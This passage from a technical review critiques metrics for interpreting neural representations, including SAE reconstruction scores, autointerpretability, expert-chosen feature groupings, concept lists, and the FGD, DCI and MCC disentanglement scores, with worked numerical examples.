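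The frequencies explain how this can happen. Korznikov and colleagues drew each feature's probability of being active from a range between 10^−5.5 and 10^−1.2, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The most frequent 9% of features have probabilities above about 10^−1.59, and their share of all feature activity is

(10^−1.2 − 10^−1.59) ÷ (10^−1.2 − 10^−5.5) ≈ 0.59

An SAE that learned only these features could therefore explain more than half of the variance. A reconstruction score measures how much of the activity an SAE accounts for, not how many of the features it has learned.

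That explanation doesn't work for their other experiment, in which all features were equally frequent. The same three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, so good reconstruction is possible even when nearly all the learned directions are wrong. For BatchTopK, one of the three, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8, whereas TopK recovered 99.9% of them.

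The features of a real language model may not resemble synthetic ones. They may not be fixed directions at all, and if they are, their number, frequencies and correlations are unknown. These details can change results substantially. TopK fell from 99.9% to 43% when only the frequencies changed, and SCR's correlation with direction match ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin varied the synthetic model.

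The data of Korznikov and colleagues may also be unrealistically hard. If k features of equal strength are active and their directions are random in n dimensions, the others typically interfere with any one of them by √((k − 1) ÷ n) times its strength. This ratio is 0.44 for 20 features in 100 dimensions and 0.26 for 160 features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B. But correlations between real features could make them harder to recover, so the comparison doesn't establish that the data is too hard.

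The objection casts more doubt on a score's success on synthetic data than on its failure. A score that tracks true quality on synthetic data may not do so on a language model, as Chanin acknowledges. But if a score ranks a perfect SAE below imperfect ones, anyone who defends it has to explain why it would do better on real data. Researchers most need ground-truth tests for autointerpretability, but Chanin could not test it on synthetic data. It requires features that a description can capture, and synthetic features have no meaning to describe.

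### Interpretability and usefulness

Researchers often justify interpretability scores by what interpretable latents would allow people to do, such as steering a model's behaviour. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether SAEs with higher scores are also more useful in this way. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity for each model, and measured interpretability with the SAEBench autointerpretability score.

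The steering experiment added a latent's direction to the model's activations while the model answered an instruction. A language model then gave the answer three ratings, each from 0 to 2, for whether it contained the intended concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any one of them is low. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 ÷ (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and a single zero makes the score zero.

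Across the 90 SAEs, Kendall's tau between interpretability and steering was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.159 to 0.419. Tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Here, the more interpretable SAE in a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Some of that association may come from sparsity, which could affect both scores. When Wang and colleagues compared only SAEs with similar sparsity, the average tau was 0.165 and its interval included zero. Tau was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs, with about 50 latents active at a time, but slightly negative among those with 520 or more.

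They then selected the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next token, which improved steering considerably. Among these latents, the association with interpretability disappeared. But they describe this analysis inconsistently, in one place as comparing interpretability with steering itself and in another as comparing it with the gain in steering from the selection. If they used the gain, a tau of zero would mean only that selection helped interpretable and uninterpretable SAEs equally.

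The weak correlation's implications for construct validity depend on the claim. If "interpretable" means that people can understand a latent, the latent doesn't also have to steer well, and a modest correlation is expected because the two concepts are different. But a researcher who uses an autointerpretability score to argue that an SAE will be good for controlling a model needs convergent evidence, and a tau of 0.3 is poor support. The correlation also compares whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether the most interpretable latents within an SAE are the best ones for steering.

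Usefulness also takes more than one form. In Roy and colleagues' study, specificity correlated positively with AUC but negatively with robustness (−0.54). Both correlations are imprecise, but they suggest that a higher score can go with more of one kind of usefulness and less of another.

### Human and model judges

If interpretability means that people can understand a latent, human judgment is the natural standard. Researchers working on topic models, which sort the words in a collection of documents into themes, reached this conclusion years before SAEs existed. They used to compare models by how well each predicted unseen documents. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Gerrish and colleagues, 2009) showed people a topic's top words plus one word that didn't belong, and asked them to find the intruder. The intruder was often harder to find in topics from models that predicted documents better.

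Paulo and Belrose adapted this test for SAE latents, using passages in place of words, and took it themselves. They found the intruder 65% of the time on average. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude Sonnet 3.5 tended to score somewhat lower than the people did, but its scores correlated with theirs at 0.84. On a smaller set of 40 latents, the two people's scores correlated with each other at 0.87, and the model's correlated with one person's at 0.86 and the other's at 0.69. These three correlations are rough because each person saw only three to five sets of passages per latent.

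Other studies report similar agreement on different tasks. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers judged whether interpretations of 40 SAE latents were plausible, and an automated score matched one researcher's verdict on 38 latents and the other's on 37. *RouterInterp* (2026), which describes how some language models route tokens between specialised subnetworks, reports that a model's judgements agreed with people's about as well as people's agreed with each other. The study found no significant difference, but it was small, so this is weak evidence that none exists.

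Raw agreement, such as the 97.3% between GPT-5-mini and Jin and colleagues' annotators, can exaggerate how well a judge does. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If GPT-5-mini and the annotators had each answered "inactive" for 95% of the passages, they would have agreed 90.5% of the time by chance. Their observed agreement of 97.3% would then give a κ of 0.72, which is still good but less impressive.

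Agreement also depends on what the judge assesses. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) compares human and model ratings of explanations of circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular behaviour. Kappa was 0.86 for accuracy on the task, 0.75 for the quality of descriptions, and only 0.48 for the soundness of plans for testing an explanation. People also agreed less with each other about the plans, which are harder to judge because a rater has to work out whether a test could prove the explanation wrong.

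Even perfect agreement would not show that the task measures understanding. A person who can predict when a latent will be active may not know what the network uses it for, and a model that imitates that person would have the same limitation.

A judge that agrees with people about one kind of model may also fail on another. After *Reading Tea Leaves*, topic-model researchers developed automated coherence scores, checked them against human ratings of the models of the time, and then used them on newer neural models. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, repeated the human ratings with neural models and found that the automated scores ranked some models above others when human raters saw no difference. The same could happen when a judge scores a new SAE design. Jin and colleagues sensibly included latents from SAEs trained with and without their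 new penalty, but they had only 30 latents to cover both kinds of SAE at five levels of sparsity. That is about three per combination, too few to show whether the judge is biased towards one kind.

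## Feature groups and concept lists chosen by experts

When data come without true factors, experts often supply a substitute. They sort a table's columns into groups, or they list concepts and annotators mark which ones appear in each image. These groups and lists are part of the measurement, as the formula is, so the same network can get a different score if the researcher sorts the columns differently or uses another list.

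### Two ways to sort one table

Roy and colleagues define a grouping as a partition of the input features, so every feature belongs to exactly one group. Their groups for Credit Default are credit, payment status, bills and payments. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, the table records a repayment status, a bill amount and an amount paid for each of six months in 2005. Hugging Face's *Default of Credit Card Clients Dataset* lists the other five columns as credit limit, sex, education, marital status and age. Roy and colleagues don't list the columns in each group. Since every column must belong to one, these five probably make up the "credit" group, although that name describes only the credit limit.

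An analyst interested in how customers' circumstances change might group the columns by time instead. The five client columns would stay together, and the other groups would be April–May, June–July and August–September. Each two-month group has two statuses, two bills and two payments, so both groupings have one group of five columns and three groups of six.

The grouping affects a latent's concentration because Roy and colleagues raise all the columns in a group together. Suppose the encoder is linear and each latent below gives equal weight to the columns it uses.

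| What the latent tracks | Concentration, grouped by kind | Concentration, grouped by period |
|---|---|---|
| The total of all six bills | 1 | 0.21 |
| Everything from August and September | 0.21 | 1 |
| The last two bills minus the first two | No response to any group | 0.50 |

A latent that responds equally to three of the four groups scores 1 − log 3 ÷ log 4, or about 0.21. If one VAE has mostly latents like the first and another has mostly latents like the second, which VAE looks more modular depends on the grouping.

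The third latent is easy to describe as "bills are rising", but grouping the features by kind misses it, because raising all six bills by the same amount doesn't change the difference between late and early bills.

### Comparison with random groups

Roy and colleagues tested their groups by randomly shuffling the features between them ten times for each network, keeping the group sizes the same. The results are averages over all 75 networks.

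| Score | Original groups | Random groups | Random as a share of original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modularity | 0.099 | 0.080 | 81% |
| Feature-group disentanglement (FGD) | 0.138 | 0.097 | 70% |

The original groups scored higher for every dataset and every type of VAE, which is good evidence that they beat chance. But most of each score remains even when the groups are meaningless. The 0.019 difference in Modularity is also more than half of the 0.033 gap between tables and dSprites, which is one of the study's main findings.

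The averages include dSprites, where a calculation, not an expert, assigned the pixels to groups. Roy and colleagues do not give the size of the difference for the tables alone, but we can calculate an upper limit from their figures. The tables account for four fifths of the networks, and the difference on dSprites was positive, so the average difference in Modularity on tables must be below 0.019 ÷ 0.8, or 0.024. Random groups therefore reach at least 74% of the tables' average score of 0.092.

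Roy and colleagues draw two conflicting conclusions from this test. They say it validates FGD as a measure of real correspondences between latents and features, which a large drop with random groups would support. In their discussion of threats to validity, they also say it shows that their results do not depend heavily on the particular grouping, but that would be supported by a small drop. The drop was moderate, so it gives some support to the first conclusion and counts somewhat against the second.

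The test also does not show that the experts' groups are better than other sensible ones. Both ways of grouping the Credit Default columns keep related columns together, so both might beat random groups and still rank the VAEs differently. Testing robustness to the choice of grouping would require comparing groupings that an expert could defend, rather than using random groups.

### Group sizes and the number of groups

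Random groups can score well above zero partly because they differ in size. Suppose a latent has no preference for any group and gives every column a weight of the same magnitude but random sign. When the researcher raises all the columns in a group, their effects partly cancel, and the typical response grows with the square root of the number of columns in the group.

Take a table with 100 columns, about as many as Adult has, and invented group sizes of 70, 20, 8 and 2. The square roots are 8.37, 4.47, 2.83 and 1.41, which as shares of their total are 0.49, 0.26, 0.17 and 0.08. The entropy of these shares is 1.204, and the maximum for four groups is log 4, or 1.386, so

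concentration = 1 − 1.204 ÷ 1.386 = 0.13

A latent with no preference thus scores higher than the study's average Modularity on tables (0.092) and about as high as its average FGD (0.136). If all the weights had the same sign, the responses would be proportional to group size and the concentration would be 0.39. With four equal groups, the concentration would be 0 in both cases.

The number of groups, G, also matters. Roy and colleagues call dividing the entropy by log G a partial correction, and it doesn't make equally unselective latents score the same. Suppose the shares are uniformly random, so that every way of dividing the response among the groups is equally likely. A proposition in *Generalized Independent Components Analysis Over Finite Alphabets* (2018) gives the expected entropy, which in natural logarithms works out as

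expected entropy = 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/G

| Groups | Datasets in the study | Expected entropy | log G | Expected concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Bank Marketing, Wine Quality | 0.833 | 1.099 | 0.24 |
| 4 | Adult, Credit Default | 1.083 | 1.386 | 0.22 |
| 5 | dSprites | 1.283 | 1.609 | 0.20 |

The real networks all scored below these values. Their latents spread their responses more evenly than uniformly random shares would, which makes the bias smaller in absolute terms but similar in proportion. The bias favours datasets with fewer groups, so it cannot explain why the tables scored lower than dSprites.

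Group size is harder to rule out as an explanation. If position affects most dSprites pixels more than any other factor does, the pixel groups could be very unequal in size, which would raise the dSprites scores. Reporting the random-group score for each dataset would show whether group size explains the result, because shuffled groups have the same number and sizes as the original ones. Subtracting the random-group score removes most of the effect of both.

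Au, Herbinger and colleagues (2021), in *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot*, met similar problems when measuring how much a predictive model relies on each group of features. They name unequal group sizes and dependence between groups as challenges. One of their simulations had three groups of ten features, with the second group almost a copy of the first. Leaving out either of the first two groups and retraining the model barely changed its error (by −0.01 and 0.00), whereas leaving out the unrelated third group raised the error by 1.01. The first two groups look useless only because each can replace the other. Judging by how poorly the third group predicts on its own, leaving out both would raise the error by about 4. An expert who combined the twenty features of the first two groups would therefore find the combined group the most important, while an expert who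 kept the two groups separate would conclude that neither matters.

Credit Default could easily have this problem, because a customer's bills in neighbouring months are probably similar, and sorting by period puts some of them into different groups.

### Concept lists for images

Computer vision researchers met the same issue before SAEs became popular. Many of their methods explain an image classifier by running it on a second set of images, called a probe dataset, in which people have labelled objects and parts. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) kept the classifier and the methods fixed and changed only the probe dataset. The classifier recognised 365 types of scene, and the probe datasets were ADE20k and Pascal.

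All three methods tested gave very different explanations when the labelled dataset changed. One method explains a prediction using the labelled concepts that best predict it. For "hockey arena", the top concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. Another method labels individual neurons, and 60 of 123 neurons got very different labels from the two datasets. For example, neuron 239 was labelled a pool-table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal.

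The remaining method finds a direction in the network's activations for each concept. For 32 concepts, the directions from the two datasets had an average cosine similarity of only 0.078, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Yet the directions detected their concepts well, with an average AUC above 0.85. A direction can therefore detect a concept well in the dataset it came from without being the only direction, or the right one, for that concept.

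These comparisons change the pictures as well as the labels, so they don't isolate the effect of the concept list. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal's pictures but 0.5% of ADE20k's. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the classifier's training data, which should help in choosing pictures but doesn't determine which concepts to label.

A longer list doesn't solve the problem either, because a list long enough to cover what a network has learned may be too long for a person to use. When Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 people to work with these explanations, the share of concepts that participants recognised in a picture fell from 72% with 8 concepts to 57% with 32. Most participants wanted no more than 32 concepts.

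*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas et al., 2026) uses such lists to score SAEs trained on the activations of image models. One list has 312 attributes of birds, such as the colour of the throat or the pattern on the belly, and the other has 80 kinds of everyday object. For each concept, the method finds the latent, or the combination of up to three latents, that best matches the annotations. The match is good when the latents are active on most pictures that show the concept and on few that don't. The SAE's score is the average match over all the concepts in the list.

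They also subtract the score of an untrained SAE with the same number of latents, because a larger SAE is more likely to match a concept by chance. Subtracting the random-group score makes the same kind of correction for tables.

A latent can match the wrong concept when two things often appear together, as when a latent for water matches "webbed feet". To test for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image editor to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, such as a bird with a plain breast and the same bird with a spotted one. They kept 2,933 pairs of birds and 2,534 pairs of everyday scenes. If the matched latents track the concept, they should switch on when the editor adds it and off when the editor removes it. The score on this test was near zero for untrained SAEs and for random activity, so it passes a control that several older metrics fail.

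The two scores sometimes disagree. On everyday scenes, matching improved as SAEs grew, but the response to edits eventually got worse for three of the four designs. More latents improved the statistical matches without making them more meaningful. Some edits are flawed, since reviewers rejected 10.7% of a sample of bird pairs that had passed an automatic check, but errors at that rate are unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

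The paired pictures are a good check on whether a latent tracks a listed concept, but they can't compensate for concepts missing from the list. If an SAE has a clear latent for birds perched on a feeder and the annotators recorded only body parts, the latent adds nothing to the SAE's score. Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that such concepts cannot be matched and leave open what the unmatched latents represent. A low score could mean that an SAE's latents are hard to understand, or that they represent understandable concepts nobody annotated.

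The concept list's level of detail also affects the score. The bird list has separate entries for a yellow head, a yellow crown and a yellow throat. An SAE with one latent for "yellow" and others for the body parts has learned a tidy description of the same birds, but none of its latents would match any of these entries well. Allowing several latents per concept partly fixes this. Scores were higher on the everyday objects than on the birds, which Klotz and colleagues attribute to a shorter list of broader and more distinct concepts. If they are right, a researcher could raise an SAE's score by choosing an easier list.

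### When several lists are correct

One might hope that better expertise would eventually produce the correct list. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, use an electrical circuit to show that there may be more than one. Current flows through a resistor, and instruments measure the temperature T, the resistance R, the current I and the voltage V. Two laws connect them:

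R = R₀ × (1 + α × (T − T₀))

V = I × R

R₀ is the resistance at a reference temperature T₀, and α describes how resistance changes with temperature. Suppose R₀ is 100 ohms at 20°C and α is 0.004 per degree. At 45°C the resistance is 110 ohms, and a current of 0.2 amperes gives a voltage of 22 volts. Anyone who knows T and I can calculate R and V, and vice versa.

All four quantities are real and measurable, but only two can vary freely. The lists (T, I), (R, V) and (T, I, R, V) are all complete. Joshi and colleagues argue that the right level of description depends on what the representation is for, and cannot be determined from the representation alone.

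The choice of list can still change the score completely. Suppose one latent tracks voltage exactly. If the list includes all four quantities, the latent matches one factor perfectly. If the list includes only temperature and current, the latent depends on both. A metric based on how closely each latent responds to a single factor will then give it a lower score, or zero if it responds equally to the two. The latent is the same in both cases, and an engineer would easily understand it.

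A list with redundant entries causes a different error. Joshi and colleagues built artificial representations of ten factors but left out one that the others fully determined. No information was lost, so a good metric should give the maximum score. Two common metrics that train a probe to predict every factor gave that score when the missing factor was the cube of one other factor. When it depended jointly on two others, as voltage depends on current and resistance, the probe failed to learn the relationship, and both metrics lowered the score as if information had been lost. A third metric, which pairs each latent with its best-matching factor and ignores the other factors, gave the maximum score even to a representation that kept only one of ten independent factors.

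Real tabular data may contain many variables that depend on one another. For example, next month's bill depends on this month's bill, the payment and any new spending, so an expert could reasonably include or omit several of these as separate factors.

### Meaningful groups and alternatives to them

An algorithm can group the columns instead of an expert, for example by putting correlated columns together. Au and colleagues distinguish these data-driven groups from knowledge-driven ones. They consider data-driven groups suitable for data with many highly correlated features, such as genetic measurements, and knowledge-driven groups for data with natural divisions, such as readings from different sensors. Roy and colleagues leave data-driven groups to future work.

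There are good reasons to have experts choose the groups instead of a clustering algorithm. Calling a latent interpretable usually implies that a person could say what it tracks. A person can name a group such as "bills", but may not be able to name a cluster that contains age, marital status and two of the six payments. A latent that responds only to this cluster would get a perfect score without being any easier to understand. Clusters could also unfairly favour certain networks. A VAE compresses a table by exploiting correlations between columns, so groups based on those correlations may partly reward it for compressing well. Clustering still requires human judgment, because someone has to choose the number of clusters and the measure of similarity.

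This argument justifies asking experts, but not relying on one team's single grouping. Grouping the Credit Default features by period is as meaningful as grouping them by kind, and nothing in the data makes either grouping correct.

A researcher can measure how much experts disagree by asking several of them to group the columns independently. Two experts agree on a pair of columns if both put the pair together or both keep it apart. The two groupings of Credit Default agree on 181 of the 253 pairs, or 72%. Random groupings of the same sizes would agree on 66% on average, because they also keep most pairs apart, so Cohen's kappa is only 0.16. If experts differ this much, a score based on one expert's grouping is a poor guide to the score another's would give.

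The next step is to score each network under every grouping that an expert proposed. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, did something similar for fairness using multiverse analysis, a method from psychology in which researchers repeat an analysis under every plausible combination of choices. They trained 61,440 models to predict who has public health insurance and evaluated each in 28 ways. The evaluations differed in whether they compared racial groups separately or as a majority and a minority, whether they left out certain groups, and which part of the population they covered. For 94.5% of the models, the fairness score, which runs from 0 to 1, varied by at least 0.9 across evaluations.

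Interpretability scores would probably vary less than the scores in Simson and colleagues' study. When that study compared racial groups separately, its score was the largest gap between any two groups, so one very small group could determine it. Modularity and FGD are averages over latents, so a single extreme value affects them less. But the study shows how easily someone could make a model look good by choosing the evaluation after seeing the results. Researchers can prevent this by fixing the list of groupings before calculating any scores and then reporting the results for every grouping.

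Comparing the experts' grouping with other groupings takes little computation for VAEs trained on tabular data, because the networks don't need retraining. Wine Quality's 11 columns can be divided into three groups in 28,501 ways, but all of them are built from the same 2,035 possible groups. A researcher could measure each latent's response to each group once, calculate all 28,501 scores from those measurements, and see where the experts' grouping ranks among them. Most of the divisions would make no sense to a chemist, though, and shouldn't count as alternatives.

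Reporting only the range of scores for each method can hide a consistent difference. Suppose VAE A scores 0.08, 0.10 and 0.13 under three experts' groupings, and VAE B scores 0.07, 0.09 and 0.12. The ranges mostly overlap, but A scores higher under every grouping. Researchers should also report the difference between the methods under each grouping. If A scores higher when the columns are grouped by kind and B scores higher when they are grouped by period, the data do not support the claim that either is more disentangled in general. They may still support the narrower claim that A is better at separating bills from payments and B is better at separating recent months from earlier ones.

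## Metrics justified by analogy with other metrics

Roy and colleagues justify feature-group disentanglement (FGD) partly by its resemblance to DCI, an established disentanglement metric. They use a common form of argument, which holds that if metric B resembles an accepted metric A, B's scores can be interpreted in the same way as A's. Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues observe in *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020) that researchers often introduce a new metric alongside a new training method to highlight that method's benefits. A link to an established metric can therefore reassure readers. But metrics with similar formulas can give very different scores, and A may be a poor measure in the setting where the researcher wants to use B.

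### How DCI and MCC work

Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, proposed DCI for data with known factors. The researcher trains a probe to predict each factor from the latents, then measures how important each latent was for each prediction. With a linear probe, a latent's importance is the absolute value of its coefficient, after rescaling all latents and factors to mean 0 and variance 1. With a random forest, which averages many decision trees, it is the share of the trees' splits that use the latent.

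Suppose there are m latents and K factors. Let P_d be latent d's importances for the K factors, written as shares of their total, and let Q_k be the m latents' importances for factor k, also written as shares. With H as the entropy again,

disentanglement of latent d = 1 − H(P_d) ÷ log K

completeness of factor k = 1 − H(Q_k) ÷ log m

Disentanglement is high when a latent helps predict only one factor, and completeness is high when only one latent helps predict a factor. The overall disentanglement score weights each latent by its total importance, so unused latents hardly count. The third part of DCI, informativeness, is the probe's prediction error.

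A representation can score well on disentanglement but poorly on completeness, sometimes for good reason. If one latent stores an angle, its value jumps when the angle passes from 360 degrees back to 0. Storing the sine and cosine in two latents avoids the jump. Carbonneau and colleagues scored four angles stored this way in eight latents. With a random forest as the probe, disentanglement was 1.0 and completeness was 0.7.

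DCI scores also depend on the probe. Eastwood and Williams tested four methods on pictures of a teapot that varied in viewing angle and colour. Principal components analysis had a disentanglement score of 0.29 with a linear probe and 0.50 with a random forest. The standard VAE and the β-VAE scored almost the same with the linear probe (0.67 and 0.66), but the β-VAE scored slightly higher with the random forest (0.86 for the VAE and 0.90 for the β-VAE). Anyone claiming that another metric equals DCI therefore has to specify the probe.

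The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is calculated without a probe. The researcher computes the absolute correlation between every factor and every latent, then pairs each factor with a different latent so that the total is as large as possible. MCC is the average over these pairs. Suppose factor 1 correlates at 0.9 with latent 1 and 0.8 with latent 2, while factor 2 correlates at 0.7 with latent 1 and 0.1 with latent 2. Pairing factor 1 with latent 1 and factor 2 with latent 2 gives a total of 1.0. Swapping the latents gives 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5, so this is the best pairing, and MCC is 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75.

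The accepted metric varies by field. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 papers from two fields that study when a network can recover the true factors, and found that 25 relied on MCC and only two on DCI. DCI is still used elsewhere. For example, *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) applies an extended version to features found by interpretability methods.

### Whether FGD equals DCI

Roy and colleagues state as a proposition that FGD equals DCI completeness if each group contains exactly one feature and the features are independent. They conclude that on data with independent factors, such as dSprites, "FGD yields the same values as DCI".

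FGD corresponds to disentanglement in DCI, so the proposition is wrong to compare it to completeness. FGD measures how concentrated a single latent's response is across groups, whereas completeness measures how concentrated a single factor is across latents. FGD also divides by the log of the number of groups (three to five in this study), while completeness divides by the log of the number of latents (ten). The mistake may have arisen because both metrics are computed over the columns of a matrix, which are factors in DCI but latents in FGD.

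The claim still fails if "completeness" is changed to "disentanglement". The proof assumes that FGD's matrix of responses becomes DCI's matrix of importances when each group has one feature, but the first records how far each latent moves when a feature changes, and the second records how much each latent helps to predict a feature. If the latents z are a linear function of the features, z = Ax, then FGD uses the entries of A, whereas DCI with a linear probe uses the entries of A⁻¹, because the probe learns x = A⁻¹z.

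A small example satisfies every condition of the proposition. Take three independent features with variance 1, each in its own group, and three latents:

z₁ = x₁, z₂ = x₁ + x₂, z₃ = x₁ + x₂ + x₃

Raising x₁ moves all three latents, raising x₂ moves the last two, and raising x₃ moves only z₃. Latent z₁ thus responds to one feature and has a concentration of 1, z₂ responds equally to two and has 1 − log 2 ÷ log 3 = 0.37, and z₃ responds equally to all three and has 0. The latents' total responses, which serve as weights, are 1, 2 and 3, so

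FGD = (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.37 + 3 × 0) ÷ 6 = 0.29

To predict the features, a linear probe has to undo the sums: x₁ = z₁, x₂ = z₂ − z₁ and x₃ = z₃ − z₂. Now z₁ and z₂ each help to predict two features, and z₃, which had the lowest concentration before, helps to predict only one. With these coefficients,

DCI disentanglement = (2 × 0.37 + 2 × 0.37 + 1 × 1) ÷ 5 = 0.50

Rescaling the latents first, as Eastwood and Williams do, raises this to 0.54. The table compares this representation with two others. Completeness is the plain average over the three features.

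| Latents | FGD | DCI disentanglement, no rescaling | DCI disentanglement, rescaled | DCI completeness, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₁ + x₂, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| x₁, x₁ + x₂, x₁ + x₃ | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| x₁, x₂ − x₁, x₃ − x₂ | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.46 |

In the second row, FGD and DCI disentanglement differ by 0.10 before rescaling and almost agree after it, but the near agreement is a coincidence. The first and third rows are more informative because FGD ranks the third representation above the first, while both parts of DCI rank them the other way around. A researcher who used FGD as a stand-in for DCI would choose the representation with the lower DCI scores.

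In this setting, if FGD is 1 and the encoder is linear and invertible, each latent responds to exactly one feature and no two latents share a feature. The probe then needs only one latent per feature, so disentanglement and completeness are also 1. But the VAEs in the study had an average FGD of about 0.14, and the scores have no guaranteed relationship that far below 1.

None of the five datasets meets the proposition's conditions anyway, because each has groups of several columns or pixels.

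The same researchers' earlier scores also cast doubt on the claim about dSprites. In their 2025 paper, the β-VAE scored higher than the standard VAE on DCI disentanglement for that dataset, but in the 2026 study it had the lower FGD. This is only suggestive, because the earlier networks had convolutional encoders and the later ones did not. dSprites has labels for its factors, so Roy and colleagues could settle the question by calculating DCI for the 15 dSprites networks they have already trained.

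### Correlated columns

Correlation within a group, which Roy and colleagues list as a threat, can strengthen the analogy. If six bill amounts rise and fall together, it is reasonable to treat them as one factor, and raising all six at once is a realistic change. The analogy is weaker when the columns in a group are barely related. A latent that mixes age, education and marital status in arbitrary proportions gets the maximum concentration if all three columns are in one group, but it would score lower on DCI if each column counted as a factor.

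Negative correlation within a group is more troublesome. Suppose a wine dataset's acidity group contains the amount of acid and the pH, which falls as acid rises. For simplicity, assume that after rescaling both, pH is exactly the negative of acid. For any given real wine, the three encoders in the table below produce the same latent.

| Weight on acid | Weight on pH | Latent for a real wine | Response when both columns rise by 1 |
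|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | acid | 1 |
| 0 | −1 | acid | 1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | acid | 0 |

For the third encoder, FGD's matrix would show no response to acidity in a latent that tracks acidity perfectly. This happens because the perturbation creates wines that don't exist, with more acid and a higher pH, and the training data don't determine how an encoder responds to them. DCI would treat the three encoders alike because it uses only the latents' values on real data.

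FGD describes the encoder better than DCI in a different case, where columns in different groups are correlated. Suppose two such columns correlate at 0.8, one latent copies the first column, and no latent tracks the second. FGD's perturbations show that the latent responds only to the first column, which gives a concentration of 1. DCI's linear probe uses the same latent to predict both columns, with coefficients of 1 and 0.8, which gives a disentanglement of only 0.01. The DCI score better describes what someone could learn from the latent. The two metrics therefore measure different things when columns are correlated, and validating one provides little evidence that the other is valid.

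### Limits of the accepted metrics

Even a metric that matched DCI or MCC perfectly would share their flaws. Joshi and colleagues tested both on representations built directly from known factors, without training a network, so any misleading score came from the metric itself. They varied the correlation between factors, the number of factors the representation kept, and the numbers of latents and samples.

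MCC is misleading when factors are correlated. Suppose two factors have correlation ρ and both latents equal their sum. Nobody could recover the two factors separately from two copies of the sum, yet

MCC = √((1 + ρ) ÷ 2)

When each latent is the sum of two factors, MCC is 0.71 if the factors are independent and 0.97 if their correlation ρ is 0.9. Joshi and colleagues show that milder mixing has the same effect. If each latent is one factor plus half of the other, MCC rises from 0.89 to 0.99 over the same range and approaches 1 as ρ does. These scores are correct, since the sum of two nearly identical factors does track both. But a score of 0.97 doesn't establish that the latents separate the factors, which is what researchers usually report MCC to show.

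DCI disentanglement has the opposite tendency. In the same experiments it fell to near zero for even moderately mixed latents, which Joshi and colleagues count as a false negative because the latents had lost no information. That seems too harsh, because Eastwood and Williams designed disentanglement to be low when latents mix factors and used the informativeness score to measure lost information. In *DCI-ES*, Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022) give an example of an evenly mixed representation that should score 0 for disentanglement although a linear probe recovers every factor perfectly. A more practical problem is that a score near zero cannot distinguish moderate from severe mixing.

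DCI disentanglement also depends on the number of latents. When every latent was a linear mixture of the same five factors, the score rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of latents grew from 1.5 to 10 times the number of factors, even though the extra latents were just as mixed as the others. This is a reason for caution when using DCI on SAEs, which have far more latents than the VAEs on which researchers first used it.

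### Dropped factors

MCC also ignores factors that have no partner, so it cannot show that a representation has dropped some.

Joshi and colleagues give two incompatible accounts of how DCI scores a representation that is missing factors. In their first figure, they report perfect disentanglement even when nine of ten factors are missing, and in their appendix they prove that the score approaches 1 as the sample grows. But in their section on dropped factors, they say that disentanglement declines steadily as the representation loses factors, and they plot the decline.

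Both accounts could be correct, for different versions of DCI. In the 2018 version with a linear probe, the importances are raw coefficients. No latent predicts a missing factor, so all its coefficients are near zero and it drops out of the score. In the 2022 version, the importances for each factor must add up to 1, so the latents still receive a total importance of 1 for a factor that none of them can predict.

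With one latent and ten independent factors, the 2018 and 2022 versions of DCI disentanglement differ as much as they can. Under the 2018 version, the latent's importance is 1 for the factor it tracks and 0 for the other nine, so disentanglement is 1. Under the 2022 version, its importance is 1 for all ten factors because there is no other latent to share it with, so disentanglement is 0. If the representation keeps nine factors and the tenth's importance is spread evenly over nine latents, disentanglement is 0.86, which fits the gradual decline in the plot. Joshi and colleagues mention both linear and tree-based probes, and software commonly scales the importances from tree-based probes to add up to 1. A mixture of versions is therefore a plausible explanation, though they don't offer it. Anyone who justifies a new metric by analogy with DCI needs to specify which version they mean.

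### Scores for pure noise

A representation of random numbers contains no information about any factor, but it will not get an MCC of 0. With n samples, the correlation between a random latent and a factor is typically about 1 ÷ √n in size, just by chance. MCC picks a well-matched latent for each factor from m candidates, and the largest of m chance correlations is roughly

noise floor = √(2 × log m ÷ n)

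where log is the natural logarithm. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the ratio m ÷ n governs the noise floor, and advise against trusting MCC when the ratio is above 0.1. Their own formula doesn't support this rule.

| Latents (m) | Samples (n) | m ÷ n | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.57 |
| 4,096 | 8,192 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 60 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| 4,096 | 300 | 13.7 | 0.24 |

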